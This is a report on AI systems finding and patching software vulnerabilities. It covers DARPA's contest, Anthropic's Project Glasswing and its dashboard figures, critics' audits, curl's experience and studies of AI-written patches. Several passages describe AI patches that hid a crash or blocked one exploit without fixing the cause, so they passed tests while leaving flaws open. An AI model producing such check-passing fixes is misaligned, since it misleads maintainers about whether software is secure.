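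In the 2024 semifinal, nearly 40 systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37 percent) and patched 15 (25 percent), taking two hours on average. The improvement in the final was large, but the two rounds were different tests. The semifinal accepted a patch only from a system that had also proved the flaw. The organizers dropped that rule for the final, gave finalists much more freedom in using computing power, and kept many of the flaws in C code easy to find so that they could test patching.

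DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Carney's slides define a task as any successful submission, whether a proof, a patch, a judgment on a warning or a set of links. At $152 per task, the teams' total spending of $359,000 implies about 2,360 successful submissions, far more than the number of distinct flaws. Dividing the total by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 each, which overstates the cost of running one system because seven teams did overlapping work. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 and produced 31 accurate patches, according to Zhang and colleagues, or roughly $3,300 per patch, including the cost of the search. That is more than twenty times DARPA's figure, though it may still be cheap compared with a specialist's time.

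The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, with 11 patches, all for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 and found that the systems had patched 12 of them.

### What drove the ranking

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80 percent more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues found that this lead came mostly from its system continuing to run, rather than from technical superiority. The organizers released the challenges in seven phases, but Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then crashed when it ran out of resources. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came second for proofs but sixth overall because of a fault in the way its system submitted patches. Theori would have finished second but for a 16.3-point penalty for inaccurate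 submissions.

Many of the flaws that teams missed were not difficult. The laboratory fuzzer found 34 of the 63. Given a proof for each flaw, Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent running a model from February 2025, wrote correct patches for 33. The study concludes that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have placed in the top three.

Mundane problems often stopped the finalists. Wireshark's test programs were so large that they filled the machines' disks. One flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded valid proofs of it. Five flaws in a single function differed only by line number, and some systems mistook them for duplicates. One of Team Atlanta's agents could patch a particular Wireshark flaw in the laboratory, but in the final it spent most of its 30-minute limit building the program. Better models alone would not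 solve problems like these, although an agent that noticed faults such as a full disk might.

Faulty patches were a more serious weakness. When two reviewers read the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check, they rejected 20. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by capping how many times a faulty loop could run. Another stopped the crash but gave an image the wrong colors along its edges. Among the finalists, the judges counted 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches as accurate but only 32 percent of Theori's and 23 percent of Fuzzing Brain's, where most of the failures came in bursts on one or two challenges. All 11 of Shellphish's were accurate, perhaps because it filtered them strictly or patched easier flaws.

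### Beyond the contest

The organizers used copies of the projects, so no maintainer had to agree to anything or read reports. A patch counted as finished once the judges accepted it, so the 45 minutes excludes the months a hospital waits for its scanner's update. The machines in the 2016 contest attacked each other, but the 2025 finalists faced no attacker searching the same code for a way in, so the results don't show whether the defenders would have been first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests could have systems attack one another's patches.

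The unplanted flaws gave the first indication of how maintainers would respond. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges security reviews, had the security firm Ada Logics check each one before anybody contacted a project. Helen Woeste of OSTIF reports in *Hack to the Future* that the engineers reproduced all 27 candidates, but that some did not count as security problems. The maintainers of the document library Apache POI, for example, warn users to expect any type of exception when it processes a file, so they do not treat a finding that merely causes one as a vulnerability. In other cases, the project had already fixed the flaw. Maintainers may therefore have no interest in a crash that earns points in a contest.

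All seven teams published their systems as promised, but for months hardly anyone else could use them. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that each depended on the contest's cloud setup, which the organizers had since shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. The researchers, several of them from Team Atlanta, rebuilt its search tools to run on a single large computer. The rebuilt version found 10 new flaws in eight projects, with a limit of $50 in model fees and 24 hours per project. Maintainers had fixed three when the paper appeared, and six reports were still waiting for a first reply.

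The rebuilt framework, also called OSS-CRS, now belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, put its total at 25 flaws in 16 projects, and Woeste adds that maintainers had fixed nine of them and were working on eight more. The Fuzzing Brain team found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and 36 of them were patched. Its share of flaws fixed was therefore 58 percent, against 36 percent for OSS-CRS, so only Fuzzing Brain exceeded the half that the defender needed in the 100-flaw example. Both percentages count fixes in the projects' own code, not on the machines that run it.

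DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the teams had earned $830,000 of it and found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Operators of critical infrastructure have been harder to sign up. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, which now sells its system commercially, told the publication that it had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some of the others thought their own security staff were sufficient, and some were interested but could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, through a partnership with the Department of Health and Human Services. It had to build an entirely new system for that work because the devices' software usually comes without source code, which the contest had supplied.

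## Project Glasswing: thousands of flaws found, far fewer fixed

In the DARPA contest, a repair was finished once the judges accepted it. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026, used a stronger model to look for flaws in software in daily use. Those flaws remain until the people responsible for the code fix them.

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, is a general-purpose frontier model. Anthropic attributes its skill at finding vulnerabilities to a broader ability to understand and change complex software. The company gave access only to selected organizations because it feared attackers would misuse a public release. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple, the hardware suppliers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo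 Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It therefore committed up to 25 times as much to computing as to donations, which can also pay for people.

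In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also planned to move its support gradually from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. In August it put $35 million in credits into its Defender Advantage Fund, SecurityWeek reported. According to TNW (2026), the grants pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, for automated scanning and patching that other projects can copy, and for designs that rule out whole classes of attack. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its existing program for vetted security professionals, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI.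 Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

### What the partners reported

By May 22, the roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the first weeks. Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic added up the total from what partners told it. It also reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

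Outsiders can check the Firefox result more easily because the browser is open source and its developer, Mozilla, announced the number itself. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. SecurityWeek reports that Mythos Preview helped Palo Alto Networks find dozens of vulnerabilities. The company's next release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

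The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source code had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical severity, compared with 10,000 in May. The partners' share comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, because partners that had found the most flaws were probably the most likely to respond. The survey total also counts verified flaws whether or not partners had repaired them.

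### From candidate to patch

The results for open-source software are better documented. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May, and its public dashboard tracks what happened to the findings (Anthropic, 2026). The figures below, as of November 2, 2026, cover a year of findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
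| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | See the two rows below |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported without review | 3,225 | 63.4% of all reports |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of all reports |
| Patched in the project's own code | 629 | 12.4% of all reports |

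The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone has checked it. Press reports that describe all 37,966 candidates as vulnerabilities are premature, because the outside security firms had not reviewed 31,590 of them.

The largest drop comes at triage. Six security firms working for Anthropic reproduce each suspected flaw, decide whether it is real and how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainer. Fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had been sent to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are in a backlog, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity, and somebody had already reported the rest.

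Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check by the firms, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every finding. It warns that these reports may include false positives. Dividing the 5,087 reports by the 6,009 confirmed flaws, which gives 85 percent, therefore doesn't measure the share of confirmed flaws that were reported.

Most maintainers answered, but at least 3,006 of the findings they acknowledged had no patch. The number could be higher, because Anthropic also counts patches from maintainers who never replied. There was one patch for every eight reports and one for every sixty candidates. Anthropic notes that users may not have installed these patches, so the hospital with the old scanner could still be exposed to a flaw that the dashboard counts as patched.

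The 94.2 percent, which Anthropic calls its true positive rate, is the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real. It includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they sit in code that an outsider can't normally reach. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how many findings were new or worth fixing. It also may not hold for the unreviewed candidates, because the firms review those rated high or critical first. Anthropic describes the count of true positives as only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

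Mythos Preview's severity ratings were less reliable than its findings. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6 percent) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4 percent) as high or critical. Nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them.

The share of reports that led to a patch has grown. As of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, a rate of 6.1 percent, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). By November, reports had roughly tripled and patches had risen more than sixfold.

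### VulnCheck's audit

The most persistent critic of these results is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about which flaws attackers are using or likely to use. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is his November audit. VulnCheck benefits if customers believe that discovery counts matter less than evidence of exploitation, just as Anthropic benefits from impressive discovery counts. Garrity grants that AI is effective at finding vulnerabilities, but he objects that the results don't match how Anthropic presented the project at launch.

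He worked mostly from the dashboard's ledger, in which Anthropic registers findings before it can publish them. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can compute it again and check that Anthropic hasn't altered them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks Garrity's count of the 7,349 entries down by status:

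| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Between early September and November 2, the number of candidates grew by 11,813 and the number of entries marked fixed grew by 15. Garrity also searched public records for CVEs he could attribute to Anthropic and found 442, about half a percent of the 93,450 published in 2026 by then. Attackers had exploited two of the 442. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

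Garrity's 217 fixes and Anthropic's 629 patches are hard to reconcile. Their counts of reports sent nearly match, since the 4,866 and the 217 add up to 5,083, four short of Anthropic's total. The gap is 412 findings that Anthropic counts as patched but the ledger does not mark as fixed. Anthropic's glossary calls a finding "patched upstream" when a patch has landed after the report was sent, but Anthropic doesn't define the ledger's status "fixed", so the published definitions don't settle the difference. Timing may explain the gap, since Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes a flaw, and a patched finding may keep its old status until then. Garrity suspects a fault in the ledger that inflates the number marked as reported.

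Garrity's 442 CVEs don't show which count of fixes is right either. Anthropic counts only 230 CVEs for everything in the ledger, so about half of his apparently belong to findings outside it, and a flaw can receive a CVE before anyone has fixed it. By either count, few reports led to a fix, 4.3 percent according to Garrity and 12.4 percent according to Anthropic.

Garrity probably misinterprets the rise in duplicates, from 2 in the September ledger to more than 1,600 in November (his article gives both 1,654 and 1,670). He sees it as confirming his prediction that the longer findings wait, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. But Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. It puts flaws that others already knew about under "withdrawn", along with retractions and edited entries, and that category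 grew by only 174.

Still, the correct reading is unflattering to Anthropic. The company acknowledges that many of the duplicates were in reports it had already sent, so some maintainers must have read about the same flaw more than once. Removing the duplicates lowered three of the dashboard's totals between October and November, including the number of unreviewed reports, which was nearly 5,000 in early October. Garrity also asks how the true positive rate could rise while duplicates and withdrawals piled up. Duplicates don't lower the rate because, according to the glossary, they count as true positives.

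### How maintainers judge the reports

Models have become much better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 percent at the beginning of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. Some maintainers have noticed the improvement. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on the encryption software OpenSSL, described the AI reports of 18 months earlier as "appalling". Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as people's and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify those right away.

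Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a data transfer tool that billions of people use indirectly. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he too finds that AI reports are typically correct, though much too wordy, and he therefore objects to the word "slop". His project has also published the most detailed account of receiving a large batch of these reports.

On November 5, curl received a single automated email from Anthropic disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, plus 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic's analysis rated one vulnerability as medium and 44 as low. Garrity's audit appeared four days later, when curl had made 34 of the reports public. The maintainers had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, provisionally accepted six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdict on all 45:

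- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were real bugs with no security consequence worth the name.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

The curl results can support either side, depending on what counts as a true positive. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 percent) pointed to a real defect, which is close to the figure on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 11 percent pointed to a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many problems as vulnerabilities. The 11 percent was below the average for reports that curl received in 2026, partly because the project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Most of the problems were theoretical ones that no user had ever run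 into.

The team spent several days of hard work assessing the batch. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through an overly long report and write the fix. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

Anthropic's own test went better. Penetration testers, who look for weaknesses with the owner's permission, assessed 97 findings in 48 projects from an early version of the scanner that curl later used. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but repeated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. But the test covered only findings rated high or critical, and curl received none of those. It also relied on testers to decide whether a flaw was real, rather than on maintainers, who also know how people use the program and what it promises to protect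 against.

Curl is also unusual because so many people and machines have already searched it. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's tool was showing an empty list. The security firm Aisle then ran its own AI system on the code. Six of its 29 reports led to CVEs, according to Fort (2026) in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Fort writes for Aisle, a competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Stenberg confirms in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) that the firm's work produced 35 CVEs in curl over about a year, more than any other group or person has found. He credits the skilled people behind the tool's findings, and Aisle's staff also contributed several dozen changes to curl's code.

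This matters for the 100-flaw example, where a defender is safest if attackers can find only the flaws the defender has already found. In curl, one strong tool found no flaws, and another promptly found more. If a single model finds nothing, that is weak evidence that an attacker with a different model would also find nothing.

### Sending the reports unchecked

The curl batch came from OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched on October 8. By then, Anthropic's reviewers and the outside firms had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and the company described itself as "bottlenecked" on people to validate findings. OSS Scanner sends the model's reports directly to enrolled projects without waiting for that validation. The reports include steps for reproducing each flaw and sometimes a suggested patch. Later scans look for new flaws and any the model missed earlier.

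The work of triage moves from Anthropic's firms to the maintainers, which is one of Garrity's objections. Anthropic has built in some protection. Projects must apply, and they can pause the reports or leave. They can also specify which inputs the scanner should treat as potentially malicious and how it should rate severity. Better guidance of this kind might have spared curl some of the 40 reports that turned out not to be vulnerabilities. An unchecked finding carries no 90-day deadline for publication, though one may begin if Anthropic later validates the flaw and tells the maintainers.

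According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for established, critical projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is sensible, since more reports would put a project that is already behind further behind. But it excludes understaffed projects, which have the most trouble fixing flaws. The older, slower route through human reviewers remains better for the volunteer who maintains the photograph library at weekends.

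GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft tried the opposite in a pilot that Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. That spares the maintainers most of the reading, but someone at GitHub or Microsoft has to do it instead, and the pilot covered far fewer projects than the 680 that have received reports from Anthropic.

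### Why so few flaws have patches

In May, Anthropic's first explanation was that it was too early to judge. By convention, a finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, and many projects were still near the start of that period. The explanation still partly holds, because many of the reports are recent. The ledger had 2,096 reported findings without a fix in September, according to Garrity's audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and 4,866 in November. But 1,596 reports had gone out by May 22. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those early reports, about 60 percent of them would have remained open more than five months later. Duplicates among the early reports would reduce that share, though probably not enough to make waiting the main explanation.

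Anthropic also believes that it misses some patches, because maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to use Claude to look for the change. Curl's experience makes this plausible. By November 18, its maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in the batch, but only the five vulnerabilities would normally get a CVE, so counting advisories would miss most of that work. Nobody has estimated how many patches go uncounted across all 680 projects.

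Overwork is better documented. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The Atlantic Council likewise describes open-source projects and the companies that support them shifting their effort from finding flaws to handling the influx. Organizations that own their code and pay people to maintain it have moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's own code and suggests fixes. They did this with a less capable model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without having to go through volunteers or coordinated disclosure.

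Many of the flaws may also be too minor for anyone to hurry. The May figures support this. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and 75 of them, or 14 percent, had been patched. Of the other 1,066 reports, 22 had led to patches, or 2 percent. Maintainers seem to have dealt with serious flaws first, although the outside firms had probably also checked more of those reports, which would make them easier to act on.

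Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs, which Garrity takes as a sign that the flaws are of little use to them. Attackers may also have had little chance to use flaws that became public only after a patch. Some of the flaws were serious. One, in the encryption library wolfSSL, which billions of devices use, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate to visitors. Its maintainers have fixed it. Of the 300 CVEs in an earlier version of Garrity's list, 180 were of high or critical severity.

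Overwork and low severity together probably explain most of the shortfall, because overworked maintainers postpone the least serious fixes. If so, the 12.4 percent overstates the danger, and the share of serious flaws with a patch would be a better measure of protection. But that share was 14 percent in May, which is an early figure but also far below the half that the defender in the 100-flaw example has to fix before better discovery starts to help. Mozilla was well above that threshold, having fixed all 271 of the flaws it reported.

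Maintainers may soon have less time to patch flaws before they are disclosed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to cut the disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days in January 2027. According to the May update, serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, which is within the new limit. But that average can include only flaws already patched, and in May 455 of the 530 serious ones were still open.

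## Whether patches written by AI can be trusted

If maintainers can't keep up with the reports, a model could also write the patches. That saves time only if the maintainers can rely on them. A correct patch must close every route to the flaw, keep the program's intended behavior and add no new flaws, but the usual test shows only that one route is closed.

Suppose an office vending machine releases a free can whenever someone presses any two buttons at once. The complaint mentions cola and water, so the technician tests each repair by pressing those two together. One repair makes the machine ignore that pair, but every other pair still produces a free can. Another disconnects the cola button, so nobody can buy cola. A third restarts the machine whenever two buttons are pressed together, and each restart empties the coin tray. All three pass the test because no free can comes out. The right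 repair, which makes the machine take payment for each can before releasing it, also passes, so the technician can't use the test to tell it from the others.

A software patch is usually tested against the input or exploit that came with the bug report. This test misses many faults, as reviewers found with the patches Claude Code wrote for the software flaws used in the DARPA contest. Two studies from 2026 measured the problem with newer models.

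### 1Password's six difficult cases

The study that got the most press attention came from 1Password, which makes a password manager. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (the acronym stands for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects"), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in versions that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to vetted security professionals.

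The study used six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, one each in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software Apache ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's Gemini command-line tool. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The developers' own fix for each was complex and affected several files, functions or paths through the code.

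Each model worked in three modes. In one it had a single attempt, in another it could revise its patch after a validator checked it, and in the third it could explore freely. For each flaw, the researchers wrote nine prompts that imitated different developers' styles and instructions. The prompts varied in accuracy, and some were wrong about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it. With 20 attempts at each combination of mode and prompt, each model made 540 patches per flaw, and the two models made 6,480 in all. The researchers then excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

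A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the application did. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary the company has since revised, 26.0 percent of the remaining 6,080 patches met that standard. Another 20.1 percent fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the application's behavior, for instance by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones. The other 53.9 percent left the flaw open, added a new one or did both.

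These are averages over good and bad instructions, and the results varied widely from one flaw to another. The models succeeded 31 percent of the time when given only vetted, correct instructions, and 15 percent of the time when given wrong ones. Even the higher rate is far below the 67 percent that the team had hypothesized, according to 1Password's summary.

More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, both models often filtered certain characters out of users' text instead of replacing the unsafe component that processes it, which would have been a sound fix. A patch that only filters characters may fail on an input nobody has tried yet.

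An attempt cost between $2 and $3 in model fees, including validation. At a success rate of 26 percent, a clean fix would take about four attempts and cost roughly $10. But someone still has to work out which of the four patches is clean. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that reviewing a patch properly often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. If they are right, cheap patches for complex flaws may save an expert little time.

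The study's weakest point is probably its grading. The model that wrote each patch graded it without its earlier context, and the other model graded it too. The researchers averaged the two grades and marked disagreements for people to review. The 26.0 percent figure therefore depends largely on the judgment of the same models that wrote the patches, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

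### Trail of Bits' reply

In September, the security firm Trail of Bits published a reply titled "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". Wheeler summarizes its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation: some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and 1Password's study used only the default reasoning settings, not the highest available. Trail of Bits counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 percent) that blocked the supplied exploit, leaving out those that seemed to draw on the official fix.

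Trail of Bits' 86 percent includes every patch that stopped the supplied exploit, while 1Password's 26 percent includes only correct patches. The 86 percent is an upper bound on complete fixes because a patch that doesn't stop the exploit can't be complete, and one that does may still leave another route open or break something. Wheeler reports that the reply itself calls the figure far too generous as a measure of full repair. The two percentages also cover different numbers of patches, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

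Trail of Bits has an interest in the outcome because it runs a patching program with OpenAI, whose model 1Password tested, and the study had criticized two of that program's patches. The firm is also connected to the study itself. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, reports that everyone who wrote it had come to 1Password from Trail of Bits. Hussain, also a former Trail of Bits employee, found arithmetic errors, a mislabeled diagram and little mention of earlier academic work in the study.

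The objection about prompts is partly justified. A study of what happens when developers give a model bad information should include bad information, but the average is then a poor guide to what a well-run project could expect. The 31 percent figure for correct guidance is more relevant. The objection about prompts doesn't account for that figure, but the objections about testing and reasoning settings might. 1Password now acknowledges feedback that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce, and it has published all the patches so that others can check the grades.

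Another critic, Davi Ottenheimer, complained that the study offers no comparison for its 26 percent figure. His hostile review on flyingpenguin, *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, points out that the first human fix was also defective in the two codebases where the paper allows a check. In one of them, the maintainers of the web server freenginx had replaced a Trail of Bits patch with one of their own that let an outsider crash the program. Two cases can't establish how often people get such fixes wrong, but they give reviewers reason not to assume that a human would have written a correct patch where an AI failed to.

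### Both measures on the same patches

A better way to compare the two standards is to apply both to the same patches. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland did this in *PatchBench* with 11 coding agents, which are models set up to work in a codebase on their own. The researchers collected 213 flaws from 32 real C and C++ projects.

The researchers first had to stop the agents from repeating fixes seen in training. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of agents' patches were very similar to the developers' original patches. So they moved old flaws into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code. They also corrected the official patches by hand to get a sound reference patch for each flaw, and dropped tasks where the official patch didn't address the root cause.

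Each agent received the code and one input that crashed the program. To check its patch, the researchers used fuzzing to generate related inputs, some of which triggered the same flaw while others were harmless. The patched program had to handle the flaw-triggering inputs safely, produce the same output as the reference version on the harmless ones, and pass the project's own tests. The table shows how the success rate falls as the checks get stricter.

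| Agent | Stops the supplied crash | Also stops related crashes | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Team Atlanta's contest system, with newer models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Theori's contest system, with a newer model | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
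| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

On average, a little over half of the patches that stopped the supplied crash were fully correct. If the same ratio held for Trail of Bits' patches, its 86 percent figure would fall to about 47 percent when counting only complete fixes. This estimate is rough because the flaws and models were different, but it suggests that the true rate is far from both headline figures.

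The most common failure, a check added close to where the program crashed, accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the supplied crash but failed a later evaluation. One case from the older benchmark, in a version of the programming language Ruby, shows why such patches fail. One part of the program bundles values together and another unpacks them. The first sometimes failed to bundle the values, which made the second crash. The developers corrected the bundling, while the agent added a check to one of the unpacking routines. This stopped the reported crash but left similar operations exposed. Worse, the program could now continue silently with the wrong values.

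Other patches removed too much code. To stop a crash in a network analysis tool, one agent deleted the section that read details of encrypted connections. The patch passed the crash test, but the tool could no longer read those details. Comparing outputs catches many such errors, and without that comparison the agents' average score would have been 8.1 points higher.

Increasing the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw raised the best agent's success rate only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent. All 11 agents failed to solve the same 67 flaws within the $5 limit. But the agents ran at medium reasoning effort, so Trail of Bits' complaint about settings applies here too.

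PatchBench is also harder than everyday patching. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report, which was true of only 92 of the 300 flaws in the older benchmark. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, a post by Team Atlanta, the winners of the DARPA contest, covers a more mixed set, the contest's own 63 flaws. By early 2026 the best combinations of agent and model patched about 71 percent of them correctly, up from about 52 percent for Claude Code with its 2025 model. Among patches that appeared to work, the share that were correct rose from about 62 to 80 percent.

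One patch in five would still be wrong after passing its tests. In the 100-flaw example, each such patch leaves open a flaw that the defender believes is closed. Even if every patch were installed in time, a defender who relied on the best PatchBench agent for flaws of that difficulty would fix 59 percent of them. That is barely above the 50 percent at which better discovery starts to help.

PatchBench's strictest check isn't available in ordinary use, because it needs a correct patch for comparison. A project can compare the program's output before and after the change, but sometimes a correct patch is supposed to change the output. Someone who knows what the program should do must then decide whether the new output is right.

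Wheeler likewise advises that AI is often good at fixes of one line or a few adjacent lines once somebody has identified the problem, and worst at complex flaws that depend on knowledge of the particular project. The missing check in the photograph library is an easy case because the fix is a single line, which the maintainer can read in a minute. For a change spread over six files, the maintainer needs help from someone with the time to understand it.

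### Who checks the patch

Patch the Planet, which OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched in June 2026, helps maintainers secure their software. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each selected project, using OpenAI's models to look for flaws. The engineer reproduces each finding, corrects its severity, removes duplicates and works on a patch with the maintainers, who decide what goes into their code.

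Patch the Planet covered 19 projects in its first week. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 proposed code changes, 37 of which the projects had accepted. The changes included new tests and features as well as security fixes. At aiohttp, a networking library, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours of receiving the reports. Clear, verified reports were apparently enough for them to do this without ready-made patches.

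By early November, according to the program's tally on Trail of Bits' website, the engineers had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and written patches for 679. Projects had accepted 472 of the patches, and the other 207 were still open. The accepted patches fixed 23 percent of the reported issues, compared with 12.4 percent on Anthropic's dashboard. The comparison is rough because the tally doesn't separate vulnerabilities from other issues.

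The tally counts every patch as either open or accepted, with no category for patches that a project rejected or replaced, as freenginx did, so 472 out of 679 should also not be read as an acceptance rate. The website quotes only satisfied maintainers, one of whom says the patches needed just minor tweaks.

Even with an expert on every project, two thirds of the issues had no patch. Experts are also scarce, and one engineer spending a week on each of the 680 projects that have received reports from Anthropic would need 13 years with no time off. Trail of Bits has tried to make some of the work reusable. It found that models rate nearly everything as critical unless a project's documentation defines what counts as a vulnerability, and that good security documentation at one cryptography library sharply reduced false alarms. It has also released two tools that help engineers check what else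 an agent changed while fixing a bug.

The GitHub and Microsoft pilot, codenamed MDASH, focuses on the step before the patch. Wolf and Cochran describe 99 checked reports across six projects, or about 16 per project, which a maintainer could plausibly read. But the headline figure counts reports, so it doesn't show whether checking findings before sending them leads to more fixes.

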